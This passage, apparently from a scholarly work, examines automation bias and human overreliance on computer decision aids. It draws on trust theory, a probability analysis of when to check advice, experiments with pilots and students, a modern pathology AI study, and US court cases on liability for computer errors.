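Bonnie Muir, another psychologist, drew on theories of trust between people to explain how users come to trust machines. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, place her 1987 model near the start of research on calibrating trust, which means matching it to how well a machine performs. In her account, users learn how far to trust a machine by observing it, so their trust should rise when it succeeds and fall when it makes visible mistakes. She recommended helping users understand how a decision aid works, showing them how reliable it is, and correcting specific false beliefs about it.

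Later experiments supported the link between trust and competence. Muir and Moray (1996) found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that any sign of incompetence in a simulated plant's controls reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance.

Muir's explanation makes the trust described in many of the case reports seem ordinary. The Tyler centre had treated 500 or more patients before its first accident, which was real evidence that the Therac-25 was safe, though weaker than it may have seemed. A machine that seriously injured one patient in 167 would have about a 5 percent chance of treating 500 without such an injury. The centre's record therefore could not rule out an injury rate that no hospital would accept.

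Users can also learn only from errors they notice, and they may count an unnoticed wrong answer as another success. At Stoke-on-Trent, nine years of unnoticed underdoses could have increased the staff's confidence in the procedure while it was doing harm.

### Why considering advice can make things worse

These explanations treat following a computer's advice as a weakness of the user or the design. In their 1989 conference paper *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen asked whether following the advice might be the better choice. They used a simple probability model in which every answer is either right or wrong.

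In their main example, the aid is right 70 percent of the time and the user, working alone, 60 percent. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but is no more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. After rejecting an answer, the user has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40 percent of the time. Overall, the user is right 55 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55). The user would have done better by ignoring the aid (60 percent) or by always accepting its advice (70 percent).

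The result changes if users have some idea when the aid, or their own judgement, is likely to fail. These figures all assume an aid that is right 70 percent of the time:

| How the user treats the aid | Right answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60 |
| Follows it every time | 70 |
| Accepts half of its advice at random | 55 |
| Accepts 70 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones | 66 |
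| Uses it only when expecting to fail alone, and predicts this correctly 70 percent of the time | 74 |

The user in the fourth row can tell good advice from bad fairly well, but still does worse than someone who always follows the advice. The user in the last row does better than either the user or the aid would alone, although that figure rests on the assumption that deciding whether to use the aid takes no time. Lehner and colleagues concluded that considering advice is counterproductive unless the user can identify when the aid, or the user, is likely to be wrong.

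Their least obvious assumption is that users cannot judge a program's answers unless there is good reason to believe otherwise. They argued that a person who is less accurate than the program, and has not yet worked on the problem, should not expect to be able to judge its answers. But checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and the user may have information that the program lacks. In the invented cholera case, a physician who had read the nurse's chart could have seen that the advice was incomplete without being better than MYCIN at bacteriology.

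Lehner and colleagues also considered users and aids that tend to get the same problems right, which is likely with expert systems because their rules come from human specialists. They thought this overlap made little difference, but their example also changed the user's accuracy after rejecting advice. If the fourth user in the table is right 60 percent of the time after a rejection, the combined accuracy is about 74 percent when the user and the aid fail independently, but 67 percent when the user can solve only problems that the aid also solves.

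### An aid that is right 90 times in 100

A simpler example shows how much work checking can take for a small gain. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. A user who always follows it gets 90 right. Another user checks all 100 answers and corrects five of the ten errors. If this user never rejects a correct answer, the total rises to 95.

Real users sometimes reject correct answers. If each wrongful rejection leads to a wrong decision, the number of right decisions is 95 minus the number of wrongful rejections. With two, the user gets 93 right, with five 90, and with eight 87. Checking therefore raises accuracy only if the user wrongly rejects fewer than five (about 5.6 percent) of the 90 correct answers.

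Let *e* be the share of the aid's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the user catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that the user wrongly rejects. Checking raises accuracy if *f* is less than *ec*/(1 − *e*). If the aid is right 99 percent of the time and the user catches half the errors, checking raises accuracy only if the user rejects less than about 0.5 percent of the correct answers. As the aid improves, it gets harder for a person to raise accuracy by checking it.

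The limit is less strict if users can recover from their own mistakes. If half of the wrongful rejections still end in a right decision, the user in the first example can wrongly reject up to ten correct answers before losing the benefit. But simply telling users to be more sceptical may not help. Woods distinguished between how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence they need before rejecting an answer. A warning mostly changes how much evidence they need, so they catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

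Checking also takes time. At three minutes a case, 100 checks take five hours. If the user wrongly rejects two correct answers, those five hours produce three extra right decisions, or one every 100 minutes. That would not be worthwhile for a minor parts order at Digital Equipment Corporation, but it would be for a radiation dose. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

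So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that nine of the aid's ten errors each cause one unit of harm and the tenth causes 100. A user who follows every answer causes 109 units of harm. A user who has an even chance of catching each error, but wrongly rejects eight correct answers at one unit each, makes more mistakes on average (13 instead of 10) but causes an average of only 62.5 units.

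The advantage disappears if the user cannot recognise the grave error. A user who catches five of the minor errors but misses the grave one causes 112 units of harm, slightly more than someone who never checks. Users who know which cases are dangerous can limit their checks to those. If the grave error is in a recognisable group of ten cases, checking the group takes 30 minutes instead of five hours. Such a check might catch an error like MYCIN's cholera advice, but only if the physician knows what the program doesn't cover.

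People can also have reason to obey a machine when wrongly ignoring it would do more harm than wrongly obeying it. In November 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver at roughly 150 knots when its control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The airspeed and the angle of the nose were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, but they abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the runway and was badly damaged, and some passengers were injured, none fatally.

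The accident looks like an error of commission, because the crew acted on a false warning when there was evidence against it, but they had a fraction of a second to choose between a probable overrun and taking off in an aircraft that might not fly. If a crash after take-off would be 100 times as bad as the overrun, stopping was the better choice as long as the warning had more than a 1 percent chance of being real. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to treat it as genuine.

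### What one bad outcome shows

Following a computer can be a sound policy even if it sometimes leads to disaster. In the first example, a person who always follows the aid makes ten wrong decisions, while a person who checks it and wrongly rejects eight correct answers makes 13 in all. Someone who reads a report of only one of the ten may conclude that the follower should have checked, although checking every answer would have led to more wrong decisions overall.

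One bad outcome therefore does not show that following the computer's advice was a bad policy. To judge the policy, a reader would need to know how often the aid was right, how well the user could detect its errors, and how much harm each kind of error caused. The short entries in Neumann's index give none of this information, and most of the full investigations lack at least one part of it.

Even if relying on an aid is a good policy overall, it is unreasonable to ignore evidence that the aid is wrong in a particular case. Suppose an aid is again wrong in ten cases out of 100, and a warning sign appears in six of those ten but in only three of the 90 correct cases. When the sign appears, the aid is wrong in six cases out of nine. A user who saw the sign but still relied on the aid's 90 percent record would overestimate the chance that it was right.

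A sign that is also common when the aid is correct is weaker evidence of an error. If it appears in 27 of the correct cases, the aid is wrong in only six of the 33 cases with the sign, or about 18 percent. Reddened skin at the Maryland hospital was a sign of this kind, so the oncologist may have been reasonable at first to consider it normal. That judgment became less reasonable as more patients showed the same reaction, and an overdose was serious enough to justify a check even when the computer was probably right.

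The sag at Hartford was a much stronger sign of error. The engineers could reasonably have trusted their analysis before they measured the roof, but its earlier successes elsewhere were not a good reason to dismiss the measurement. Probability analysis is therefore a much better defense of people who followed a computer with no warning, or with only weak evidence against it, than of the Hartford engineers.

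### What users did not know

Users in the 1980s seldom had the numbers for such a calculation. Neither the Therac-25 operators nor the pharmacists could tell how often their machines were wrong. Even with an accurate average error rate, users of a brittle program would not have known in which cases it was wrong.

Developers had reasons not to show users how their systems worked or where they were weak. Lehner and colleagues observed that few aids showed users where the aid was likely to be wrong, and that someone trying to get an aid into use was unlikely to advertise its weaknesses. Woods had heard developers of commercial systems worry that competitors could learn from the chain of rules behind an answer if users were shown it. Yet Lehner and a colleague had earlier found that even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked could greatly improve users' performance.

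This reply weakens the defence of following the computer, since users could not have based that policy on an error rate they did not know. It does not show that they should have checked everything, because they also did not know how many correct answers they would wrongly reject. They could have carefully checked a random sample of answers. If an aid is wrong 10 percent of the time, a sample of 30 has only about a 4 percent chance of containing no errors. Such a test can miss rare, grave errors, and a busy operator could seldom carry it out. A hospital or a manufacturer could, so ignorance excuses individual users more than it excuses the organisations that gave them the computers.

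Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 classification also covers these organisations. Besides misuse and disuse, it includes abuse, in which designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without properly considering how it will affect the people who work with it. The operator is then left with whatever tasks have not been automated, much as Bainbridge had described. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

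Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs in 100 of 100,000 cases, and an alarm detects 99 of them but also goes off in 2 percent of the safe cases. That adds 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. Users who learn from experience, as Muir described, will come to ignore the alarm, and an investigator may later blame them for disuse when the cause was the alarm's setting.

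Hindsight can distort the use of this category as much as it distorts judgments of overreliance, since "due regard" is easier to define after an accident. But in the Therac-25 case, interlocks were missing and error numbers were unexplained before anyone was hurt. An operator who pressed P to proceed was using the machine the way its designers had set it up.

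## Experiments on people given wrong computer advice

Experiments allow comparisons that were impossible for the accident in Tyler, which nobody could rerun with another operator, or with the same operator and no computer. Experimenters give people a decision aid that is wrong on certain problems, and compare their results with those of people who have a different aid or none. In 1985 Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He asked how much expertise a person needs to recognise a wrong answer, and whether people could spot one because it looked odd for that type of problem or because they had learned where the machine usually went wrong.

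### Whether expertise protects people

In 1991, R. P. Will published an experiment in which expert and novice petroleum engineers used an expert system designed to give wrong advice. Researchers usually cite the result as evidence that experience gave little protection, and that engineers in both groups could be confident in a wrong answer. An engineer who feels sure of an answer has little reason to ask a colleague to check it.

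Planting a wrong answer settles the first question of the four-part test in advance, but not the third. If the data in front of the engineers were consistent with the system's conclusion, they had no reason to reject it. An experiment on overreliance therefore has to give participants access to evidence against the advice and, ideally, record whether they looked at it.

Later medical research suggests that experience reduces overreliance somewhat. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a program disagreed with it. But revising more often is not always a bias, since a beginner who is less accurate than the program may be right to defer to it.

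How people use a program may matter as much as how much they know. In 1987 Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods reported how technicians used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program chose the tests, and the technician carried them out and entered the results, much as a physician answered MYCIN's questions. The program ran into trouble when something happened that its designers had not expected, such as a technician misunderstanding an instruction. Passive technicians kept following its instructions. They did worse than active technicians, who worked out where its questions were leading, noticed when it had gone wrong, and redirected it or tried something of their own.

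However, nobody had assigned the technicians to be active or passive. Those who understood the equipment best may have been active for that reason, and telling the others to take more initiative might not have made them as successful. The study is better evidence about the program, which could not detect when it had gone wrong. Its only safeguard was a technician who did more than follow instructions.

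### A route between two thunderstorms

Layton, a graduate student at Ohio State University, avoided this problem by randomly assigning pilots to different kinds of help with flight planning. He published the study with Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy in 1994, after describing it in the FAA's *Phase II Progress Report* (1993).

Thirty male airline pilots took part, ten in each group. After about an hour's training, they all solved the same four problems in the same order. In each problem the weather had changed during a flight, and the pilot had to decide what to do. The groups had different tools:

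- Pilots in the sketching group drew a route on a map, one navigation point at a time. The computer then calculated the arrival time, the remaining fuel and any turbulence, and proposed the most economical altitudes.
- Pilots in the request group could also set limits, such as the worst turbulence or rain they would accept, and ask for the route that met them with the least fuel.
- Pilots in the automatic group received a proposed route as soon as the problem appeared. They could then ask for others or sketch their own.

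| Problem | What the computer offered | Pilots who only sketched | Pilots who had computer routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fairly direct route near a storm | Tended to stay farther from the storm and compare more routes | Mostly accepted it |
| 2 | An economical route that avoided all the bad weather | Four of the ten used a great deal of extra fuel | Found it quickly |
| 3 | A route between two large thunderstorm cells, or a safer detour, depending on the limits | With few exceptions, avoided the weather completely | Chose the risky route more often |
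| 4 | An economical route | Divided almost evenly between this and a route with more margin | The automatic group favoured the economical route, and the request group divided almost evenly |

The third problem tested what pilots would do with a poor plan. When a pilot allowed no turbulence and no rain, the computer planned a route through a gap between two cells of a volatile storm, which Layton called a risky practice at best. When a pilot allowed a little turbulence and light rain, the route went around most of the storm and used slightly more fuel. The stricter limits produced the more dangerous route because the program did not check whether a route would still be safe if the weather changed, though Layton suspected that some pilots assumed it did.

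Several pilots with computer routes examined both options and still chose the gap. They had seen a better route and were free to take it, so their choice satisfies the second and third parts of the four-part test. Nearly all the pilots who had chosen the gap changed their minds when Layton later questioned them. They evidently knew enough to recognise the danger once something drew their attention to it, although the questioning itself may have suggested they had made a mistake.

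The comparison with the sketching group helps answer the fourth question, whether the computer's advice caused people's choices. Suppose, with invented figures, that six of ten pilots with a computer route choose the gap, as do two of ten without one. The computer then probably accounts for about four of the six choices, but nobody can say which four, because some of the pilots would have chosen the gap anyway. An experiment can therefore show that advice changed a group's decisions even when it cannot explain any one person's decision, whereas an accident investigator usually has only one person's decision to study.

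Pilots who had to draw every route themselves also sometimes chose badly. In the third problem, this sketching group struggled considerably to find a suitable route, and one pilot chose a detour that would have used part of his required fuel reserve before landing. In the second, some pilots did not examine the wind data and chose a route into strong headwinds. Nearly all the pilots who had chosen an inefficient route later said they preferred the computer's. The computer would have looked harmful if Layton had used only the third problem, and almost entirely beneficial if he had used only the second.

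The fourth problem suggests that the timing of advice matters. Pilots who could ask the computer for a route split between the two options much as pilots without computer suggestions did, but pilots who received a route at the start tended to favour it even after looking at both options. Layton concluded that the automatic proposal drew attention away from data the pilots needed for a good decision. Eight years earlier, Woods had asked whether a machine that offered its own solution would broaden or narrow a person's search for alternatives, and this result suggests that it narrows the search. But the groups were small. If each of ten pilots had an even chance of choosing either route, seven or more would choose the economical one about 17 percent of the time.

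### Missing what the machine missed

Unlike the pilots in Layton's study, who had a proposal to consider, the crews in many of the aviation accidents had only a machine that seemed to be working. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this situation in an experiment published in 1993.

Their participants, who were not pilots, did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic monitor watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to catch any fault the monitor missed. For some participants, the monitor caught the same share of faults throughout, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

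When participants had other work to do, those whose monitor had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 percent for those whose monitor varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught most of the missed faults whether the monitor's reliability varied or not, so the low detection rate came from the combination of constant reliability and other work.

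A more reliable machine can leave the combination of machine and person less reliable. The more reliable constant monitor caught 87.5 percent of faults by itself, and a person who caught a third of the rest would raise the total to about 92 percent. The varying monitor caught about 72 percent on average, but people who caught 82 percent of the rest would raise the total to about 95 percent. This isn't a reason for designers to make equipment unreliable, because the extra watching takes effort that people may need for other work.

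Neville Moray later objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone with three jobs cannot watch the gauges all the time, and will miss some events even with the best possible division of attention. To show that people checked too seldom, an experimenter would need to work out how often they should have looked. The objection applies to the word "complacency" more than to the result, because participants whose monitor varied in reliability had the same three jobs and still caught far more of its failures.

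In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated juice pasteurising plant, using either automatic or manual control as they chose. The experimenters introduced faults and asked participants how much they trusted the plant's controllers. Trust dropped when a fault appeared and then gradually recovered, but it did not fully explain whether people chose automatic or manual control. Lee and Moray proposed that the choice depends on how much people trust the machine compared with how confident they are in their own ability to do the job.

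Their proposal explains how two people who trust a machine equally can behave differently. A skilled operator with moderate trust in an automatic controller may switch it off, while a nervous beginner with the same trust leaves it on. The proposal also implies that building users' skills can change how much they rely on a machine, even if the machine and its reputation stay the same. Whether that change is an improvement depends on whether their confidence is justified.

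### Omission and commission with and without an aid

After finding signs of overreliance in confidential pilot reports, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues began writing about automation bias in 1996. They then measured it directly in a study published in 1998, in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator whose automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by loading the wrong altitude after an instruction from air traffic control. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the failures, though they could have found each one on their displays.

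The simulator also displayed a false message about an engine fire that the other engine instruments did not support, and the pilots shut the engine down. When they described their decisions afterwards, some remembered other signs of fire that would have justified the shutdown but had never appeared. They apparently did not mean to mislead anyone. Investigators of real accidents often depend on people's memories to answer the fourth question of the test.

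Every pilot in that experiment had the automation, so the results could not show how many failures they would have missed without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick provided that comparison in 1999, using students doing a simulated flight task. One group had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and the other had only the instruments. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the researchers told participants that the computer was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were.

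| Event | Students with the computer | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer failed to report a problem | Missed about 41 percent | Missed about 3 percent |
| The computer recommended a wrong action | Followed it about 65 percent of the time | No recommendation to follow |

The comparison satisfies most of the four-part test by design. The computer was wrong or silent, and the students could act otherwise and had accurate instruments in front of them. Both groups saw the same instrument readings, so the difference between 41 and 3 percent is also hard to explain without the computer.

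Computers of this kind may still do more good than harm. When the computer in the experiments was right, according to Alberdi and colleagues, people who had it made more correct responses than people who did not. Whether this makes up for the omissions depends largely on how hard the job is without help. Suppose that 100 problems arise and the computer reports 94 of them. Students who miss 3 percent without the computer would miss three. Students with it miss about 2.5 of the six unreported problems, so they do better overall only if they miss fewer than about 0.5 of the other 94. In a harder job, where people without the computer miss 20 of 100, people with it could miss up to 17 of the reported problems and still do better.

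An error of omission may also have causes other than a decision to leave the watching to the machine. In a diagram based on their work on breast X-rays, Alberdi and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a warning aid can make people miss more:

- People may stop searching before they have looked at everything, sometimes because false prompts have taken up their time.
- They may give the prompts more meaning than the designers intended, for example by treating an unmarked area as healthy.
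- They may demand stronger evidence before acting without a prompt, so that a doubtful sign that once led to a further test no longer does.

The 41 percent could include errors of all three kinds. Fewer false prompts would reduce errors from unfinished searches, but would do little to prevent errors by people who have become less willing to act on a doubtful sign.

### What changes outside the laboratory

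A researcher who plants an error knows that it is there, how often it occurs and what evidence contradicts it. Case reports seldom include any of this information. Experiments also record people's successes, which are missing from accident files. Skitka's students, for example, noticed 59 percent of the problems that the computer failed to report.

Rates can be compared across fields only if they measure the same thing. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical research in which wrong advice from a program overturned a correct judgement in 6 to 11 percent of cases. They also cite an analysis of several studies in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26 percent. This increase is relative, so if clinicians would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases without help, they would be wrong in about 25 with bad advice. Neither the 6 to 11 percent nor the 26 percent can be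 compared with the 65 percent of wrong recommendations that Skitka's students followed, because the 65 percent covers only cases in which the computer recommended something wrong.

In *Behind Human Error* (1994), Woods, Johannesen and colleagues questioned how far laboratory results could explain disasters. They pointed out that many of the results came from college students making quick judgements in artificial tasks, and that some researchers had applied the results to a disaster without examining it in detail. This criticism is fair for the experiment with students on a simulated flight task, but it applies less to Layton's study and the 1998 simulator study, in which airline pilots worked on problems from their own profession.

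Even professionals may behave differently when nothing is at stake. The pilot who sent an imaginary aircraft between two thunderstorms was in no danger and had no passengers. Real danger might have made him check more carefully. But a real flight might also have brought the fatigue and distraction that the China Airlines captain faced, which were absent from Layton's quiet room. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

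The participants also had little experience with the machines. Layton's pilots had used his program for an hour, far less than the staff in Tyler had used the Therac-25. If trust grows with every trouble-free use, a short experiment will underestimate how much people come to rely on a machine. But an hour is also too short for people to learn where a machine is weak, as they do with long use.

Experimenters usually plant errors much more often than real ones occur, because they cannot wait for a once-a-year fault in a two-hour session. In the 1993 experiment, even the better monitor missed one fault in eight, so participants met failures repeatedly and could learn to expect them. A crew whose equipment has failed once in ten years has much less reason to expect a failure. The detection rate of 33 percent may therefore overstate how often crews would notice failures in very reliable equipment,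 although people in a simulator also have less reason to stay alert than real crews do.

Participants may also follow a computer because they think the experimenter wants them to. A student who receives a decision aid from a psychologist could reasonably suppose that using it is part of the task, which makes it harder to tell whether the student is deferring to the computer or to the psychologist. Hospitals and airlines put similar pressure on their staff when they install a machine and tell them to use it.

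The experiments are strongest as evidence that wrong advice, or silence from a warning system, can cause errors people would not otherwise make, and much weaker as evidence of how often this happened in hospitals and cockpits. Their percentages cannot be applied to the Therac-25 operators or the crew of the Vincennes, who had different training, different information and much more to lose.

### Commenting on the user's own answer

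Woods wanted designers to stop building machines that present a solution, and he recommended, as one alternative, a program that comments on the user's plan. ONCOCIN, the cancer program that MYCIN's designers built later, worked this way. Silverman and Wenig (1993) describe the general method in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*. An expert system takes in a problem and produces a solution, whereas a critic also takes in the user's proposed solution and comments on what seems wrong with it.

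A critic program works out its own answer to selected parts of the problem and compares it with the user's. It then decides whether any difference is worth interrupting for, and explains it in a way that disturbs the user's plan as little as possible. A simple example is a spelling checker, which can find mistakes in a letter even though it cannot write one. Some critics wait until the user has finished, and others interrupt as soon as they detect an error.

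The method should reduce errors of commission, since users have already formed an opinion, and it keeps them in practice. In 1999 Stephanie Guerlain, Smith and their colleagues tested a critic with hospital laboratory staff who had to identify antibodies in patients' blood. Staff who received the program's comments made fewer wrong identifications than staff who used it with the comments switched off. In one case outside the program's knowledge, where an ordinary expert system would be most likely to mislead its user, staff with comments did no worse than those without. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a single case.

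As with ONCOCIN, users may take a critic's silence as approval. The instructions for the breast X-ray program were meant to prevent a related mistake. Readers were to examine the X-rays before seeing the computer's marks, and if they had decided to recall a patient for more tests, they were not to change their minds because a mark was absent. But Alberdi and colleagues described how a reader could follow this rule and still rely on the program too much. A reader who sees a doubtful sign may put off deciding whether to recall the patient, expecting the computer to mark the area if it matters. If no mark appears, the reader has made no earlier decision for the rule to protect. Asking people to answer first therefore works only if they actually decide before seeing the computer's advice.

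Silverman and Wenig also warned that a comment does not suit every mistake. Experts who have overlooked a fact they know may need only a reminder, but if they never learned it, the program has to teach it on the spot. A critic that cannot tell these situations apart may lecture people on things they already know, and they may then start ignoring it.

### Accountability and training

Making people answer for their decisions is a cheaper remedy, but experiments on it have had mixed results. In the 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues told some of the pilots that they would have to justify their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the results, and careful pilots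 may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable.

The same instruction worked with students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The difference between the two studies may reflect the participants' jobs. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to a regulator, so an interview with a psychologist would add little accountability, while the students had none until the experimenters imposed it. If so, accountability would help most with people who currently have none, and rather little with physicians and pilots.

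Accountability can also backfire where people lack the means to check, because it adds to the pressure Woods had described to accept every answer.

In another study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues tested training and compared people working alone with pairs. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission, but not errors of omission. This is understandable, because a wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to question, whereas an omission occurs when the computer shows nothing, so nothing prompts the person to remember the training. The finding is discouraging for aviation, since both accidents that the NTSB attributed partly to overreliance involved crews who watched a machine too little.

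Pairs of students in this experiment missed problems the computer did not report, and followed its wrong recommendations, as often as people working alone. Two people who each expect the computer to raise the alarm are not independent checks on it, and each may also expect the other to be watching. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues found a similar result when they tested professional crews in 2001.

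How people learn to use a machine may matter more than a warning about it. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) linked passive monitoring to training in which operators learn a fixed response to each signal. An operator trained this way knows what to do when a light comes on, but is less prepared to work out what is wrong when no light does. Elin Bahner and her colleagues reported in 2008 that engineering students who had experienced a decision aid's failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it might fail. Some of the students who had seen it fail still followed a wrong diagnosis later.

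For preventing errors of omission, a required check looks more promising than general advice to be careful. The NTSB proposed one such check, speed callouts, in 1984, but none of these experiments tested it. Callouts could also become a habit performed without attention, like the written logs that Bainbridge described.

### Current AI

The effect still occurs with modern image-recognition software. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI program's estimates. The program was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With the program, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct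 side of 25 percent, a threshold used to decide whether a sample is suitable for a genetic test. In 560 estimates made with the program, experts changed 38 correct answers to wrong ones after wrong advice (about 7 percent) and corrected 29 wrong answers after correct advice. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct answers more often, but the average error in those changed answers rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. Experts with more years of practice relied on the program less.

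The 7 percent is hard to interpret precisely. It counts all 560 estimates, including those for which the program was right, so the rate must have been higher among experts who started with a correct answer and received wrong advice. But some experts would have changed their estimates on a second attempt even without advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how many. Users of general-purpose AI face a further difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls its abilities "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that seem simpler. A physician could at least learn that MYCIN covered bacteria and little else, while someone who has watched a general-purpose system solve a hard problem has much less idea where it will next make a mistake.

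## What courts and professional bodies made of reliance on computers

Experimenters can count how many people follow a planted wrong answer, but a court usually has to decide who should pay for the result after one person followed one answer. In American law of the 1980s, the rule closest to this question was section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of case law written by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. It is not a statute, but courts often adopt its wording.

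### When reliance is justified

Section 552 concerns false information that people use in business. The supplier is liable for a financial loss if four conditions hold:

- The supplier gave the information in the course of business, or had some other financial interest in the transaction.
- The information was false, and its purpose was to guide others in their business transactions.
- The supplier did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it.
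- The recipient lost money by relying on it, and the reliance was "justifiable".

The word "justifiable" largely overlaps with the third question of the four-part test, which is whether contrary evidence was at hand. Someone who used a figure despite good evidence that it was wrong will struggle to show that the reliance was justifiable, so overreliance can defeat a claim. But a person who was right to trust the figure can also lose, because a supplier who took reasonable care is not liable for a mistake. The section covers only lost money, so an injured patient would have to sue under other rules.

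### A burned school and an unsuitable computer

George Cole, a California lawyer, set out the section and two court cases in a note dated 10 December 1987 to AIList Digest (1987), an electronic newsletter on artificial intelligence. A reader forwarded it to RISKS, where people were already arguing about whether anyone could sue over an expert system's advice.

The older case, *Independent Sch. D. No. 454, Minn. v. Statistical Tab. Corp* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1973), followed a fire at Fairmont Junior High School in Minnesota. The following account is based on the school district's allegations. The district had hired appraisers to value the building and had insured it for the amount they gave, which was well below its replacement cost. The appraisers blamed Statistical Tabulating Corporation, a Chicago data bureau that had processed their figures. They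 settled with the district for $238,000, and the district then sued the bureau for the same sum.

The bureau asked the court to dismiss the suit, partly because it had no contract with the district. Judge Bauer refused, relying on a 1969 Illinois Supreme Court decision that people could sue a surveyor over an inaccurate plan even though they had not ordered it. The bureau, like the surveyor, allegedly knew who would use its work. Only a small group could suffer a loss, nobody had corrected the error, and an innocent user would otherwise bear the cost. Bauer also thought that liability would make "computer operators" more careful. Unlike the surveyor, the bureau had given no guarantee, but Bauer gave this difference little weight because the law requires careful work whether or not anyone promises it.

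Bauer decided only that the suit could go ahead. At that stage a judge takes the allegations as true, so nobody had yet proved that the bureau miscalculated. Cole's note nevertheless presented the miscalculation as fact. Bauer did not mention section 552 or examine whether the district should have doubted the valuation.

The district probably had no reason to doubt the figure, since it had paid specialists to get it right. The appraisers are more likely to have relied on it too much, because they knew what buildings cost and might have noticed that it was too low. They settled, so the court never had to consider whether they had checked it.

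In *Black, Jackson & Simmons Insurance Brokerage, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corp* (1982), an Illinois Appellate Court case, an insurance brokerage had bought a computer from IBM and, on IBM's recommendation, software from a firm called Lubin-Bergman. The brokerage said the computer had a smaller disc and a slower printer than the system it had seen demonstrated, and would not work with the software. It sued both companies for lost profits, salaries and other costs, arguing that they had carelessly claimed they could supply a suitable system.

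The brokerage lost. Illinois courts did not generally allow a buyer to recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence, because a buyer and a seller can agree in their contract who bears the risk that a product will disappoint. The courts made an exception, based largely on section 552, for suppliers of information. The section's wording covers anyone who supplies false information "in the course of his business", but the court followed earlier Illinois decisions that also required the defendant to be in the business of supplying information and the information to guide the claimant's dealings with third parties. IBM and Lubin-Bergman sold merchandise, and their statements to the brokerage concerned only the purchase itself. A separate claim against Lubin-Bergman for breach of warranty was still before the trial court.

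Neither decision settled when a person may rely on a computer's answer. The brokerage had believed a sales recommendation and had no wrong output to complain about. The cases also leave unclear how an Illinois court would have treated an expert system. A firm that runs the program and sells the answers resembles the data bureau, while a firm that sells the program on a disk resembles IBM. The customer may get the same wrong answer from either.

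The 1969 Kentucky case Ford Motor Credit Company v. Swarens came closer to the question. The company repossessed a customer's car for missed payments after he had shown its agents cancelled cheques proving he had paid. It explained that a computer had made a mistake. The state's highest court replied that "trust in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense" when the company had had repeated chances to avoid the error. The records were wrong, the agents could have checked them, and they had seen the cheques. The company's explanation also supports answering yes to the fourth question, although a company in court has an obvious reason to blame its computer. The program kept accounts and gave no expert advice, but this is one of the clearest findings of overreliance in any official record of the period.

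### "Can you sue an expert system?"

The RISKS discussion began when Barry Stevens asked whom he could sue if an expert system gave bad advice. The original example, raised two months after the stock market crash of October 1987, was a program that gave personal financial advice. Jerry Leichter found it "extremely disturbing" that anyone considered the question interesting. He called this a symptom of misplaced trust in computers and of the belief that a computer's answer must be right. Several readers disagreed with him in the 15 December issue of *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1987).

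Leichter may have been right that people trust such advice enough to act on it, but the question is poor evidence of that trust, because someone who wants to sue over an answer no longer believes it was right.

William Brown accepted that professionals who understood a program's limits, and knew that its output was only an opinion, could not reasonably sue if relying on it harmed them. He thought very few users would fit this description. He imagined a program that gave a night-shift doctor in a hospital emergency room the knowledge of twenty top specialists. The doctor would have no time to second-guess it or look up its references, and if its advice was incomplete, someone would sooner or later die as a result. Brown asked whether the doctor should be responsible for following advice in an unfamiliar specialty, and whether a hospital should let patients die for lack of quick decisions rather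 than buy the program. He wanted juries to decide each case on its facts, because he thought blanket protection for software vendors would be as wrong as making them responsible for everything.

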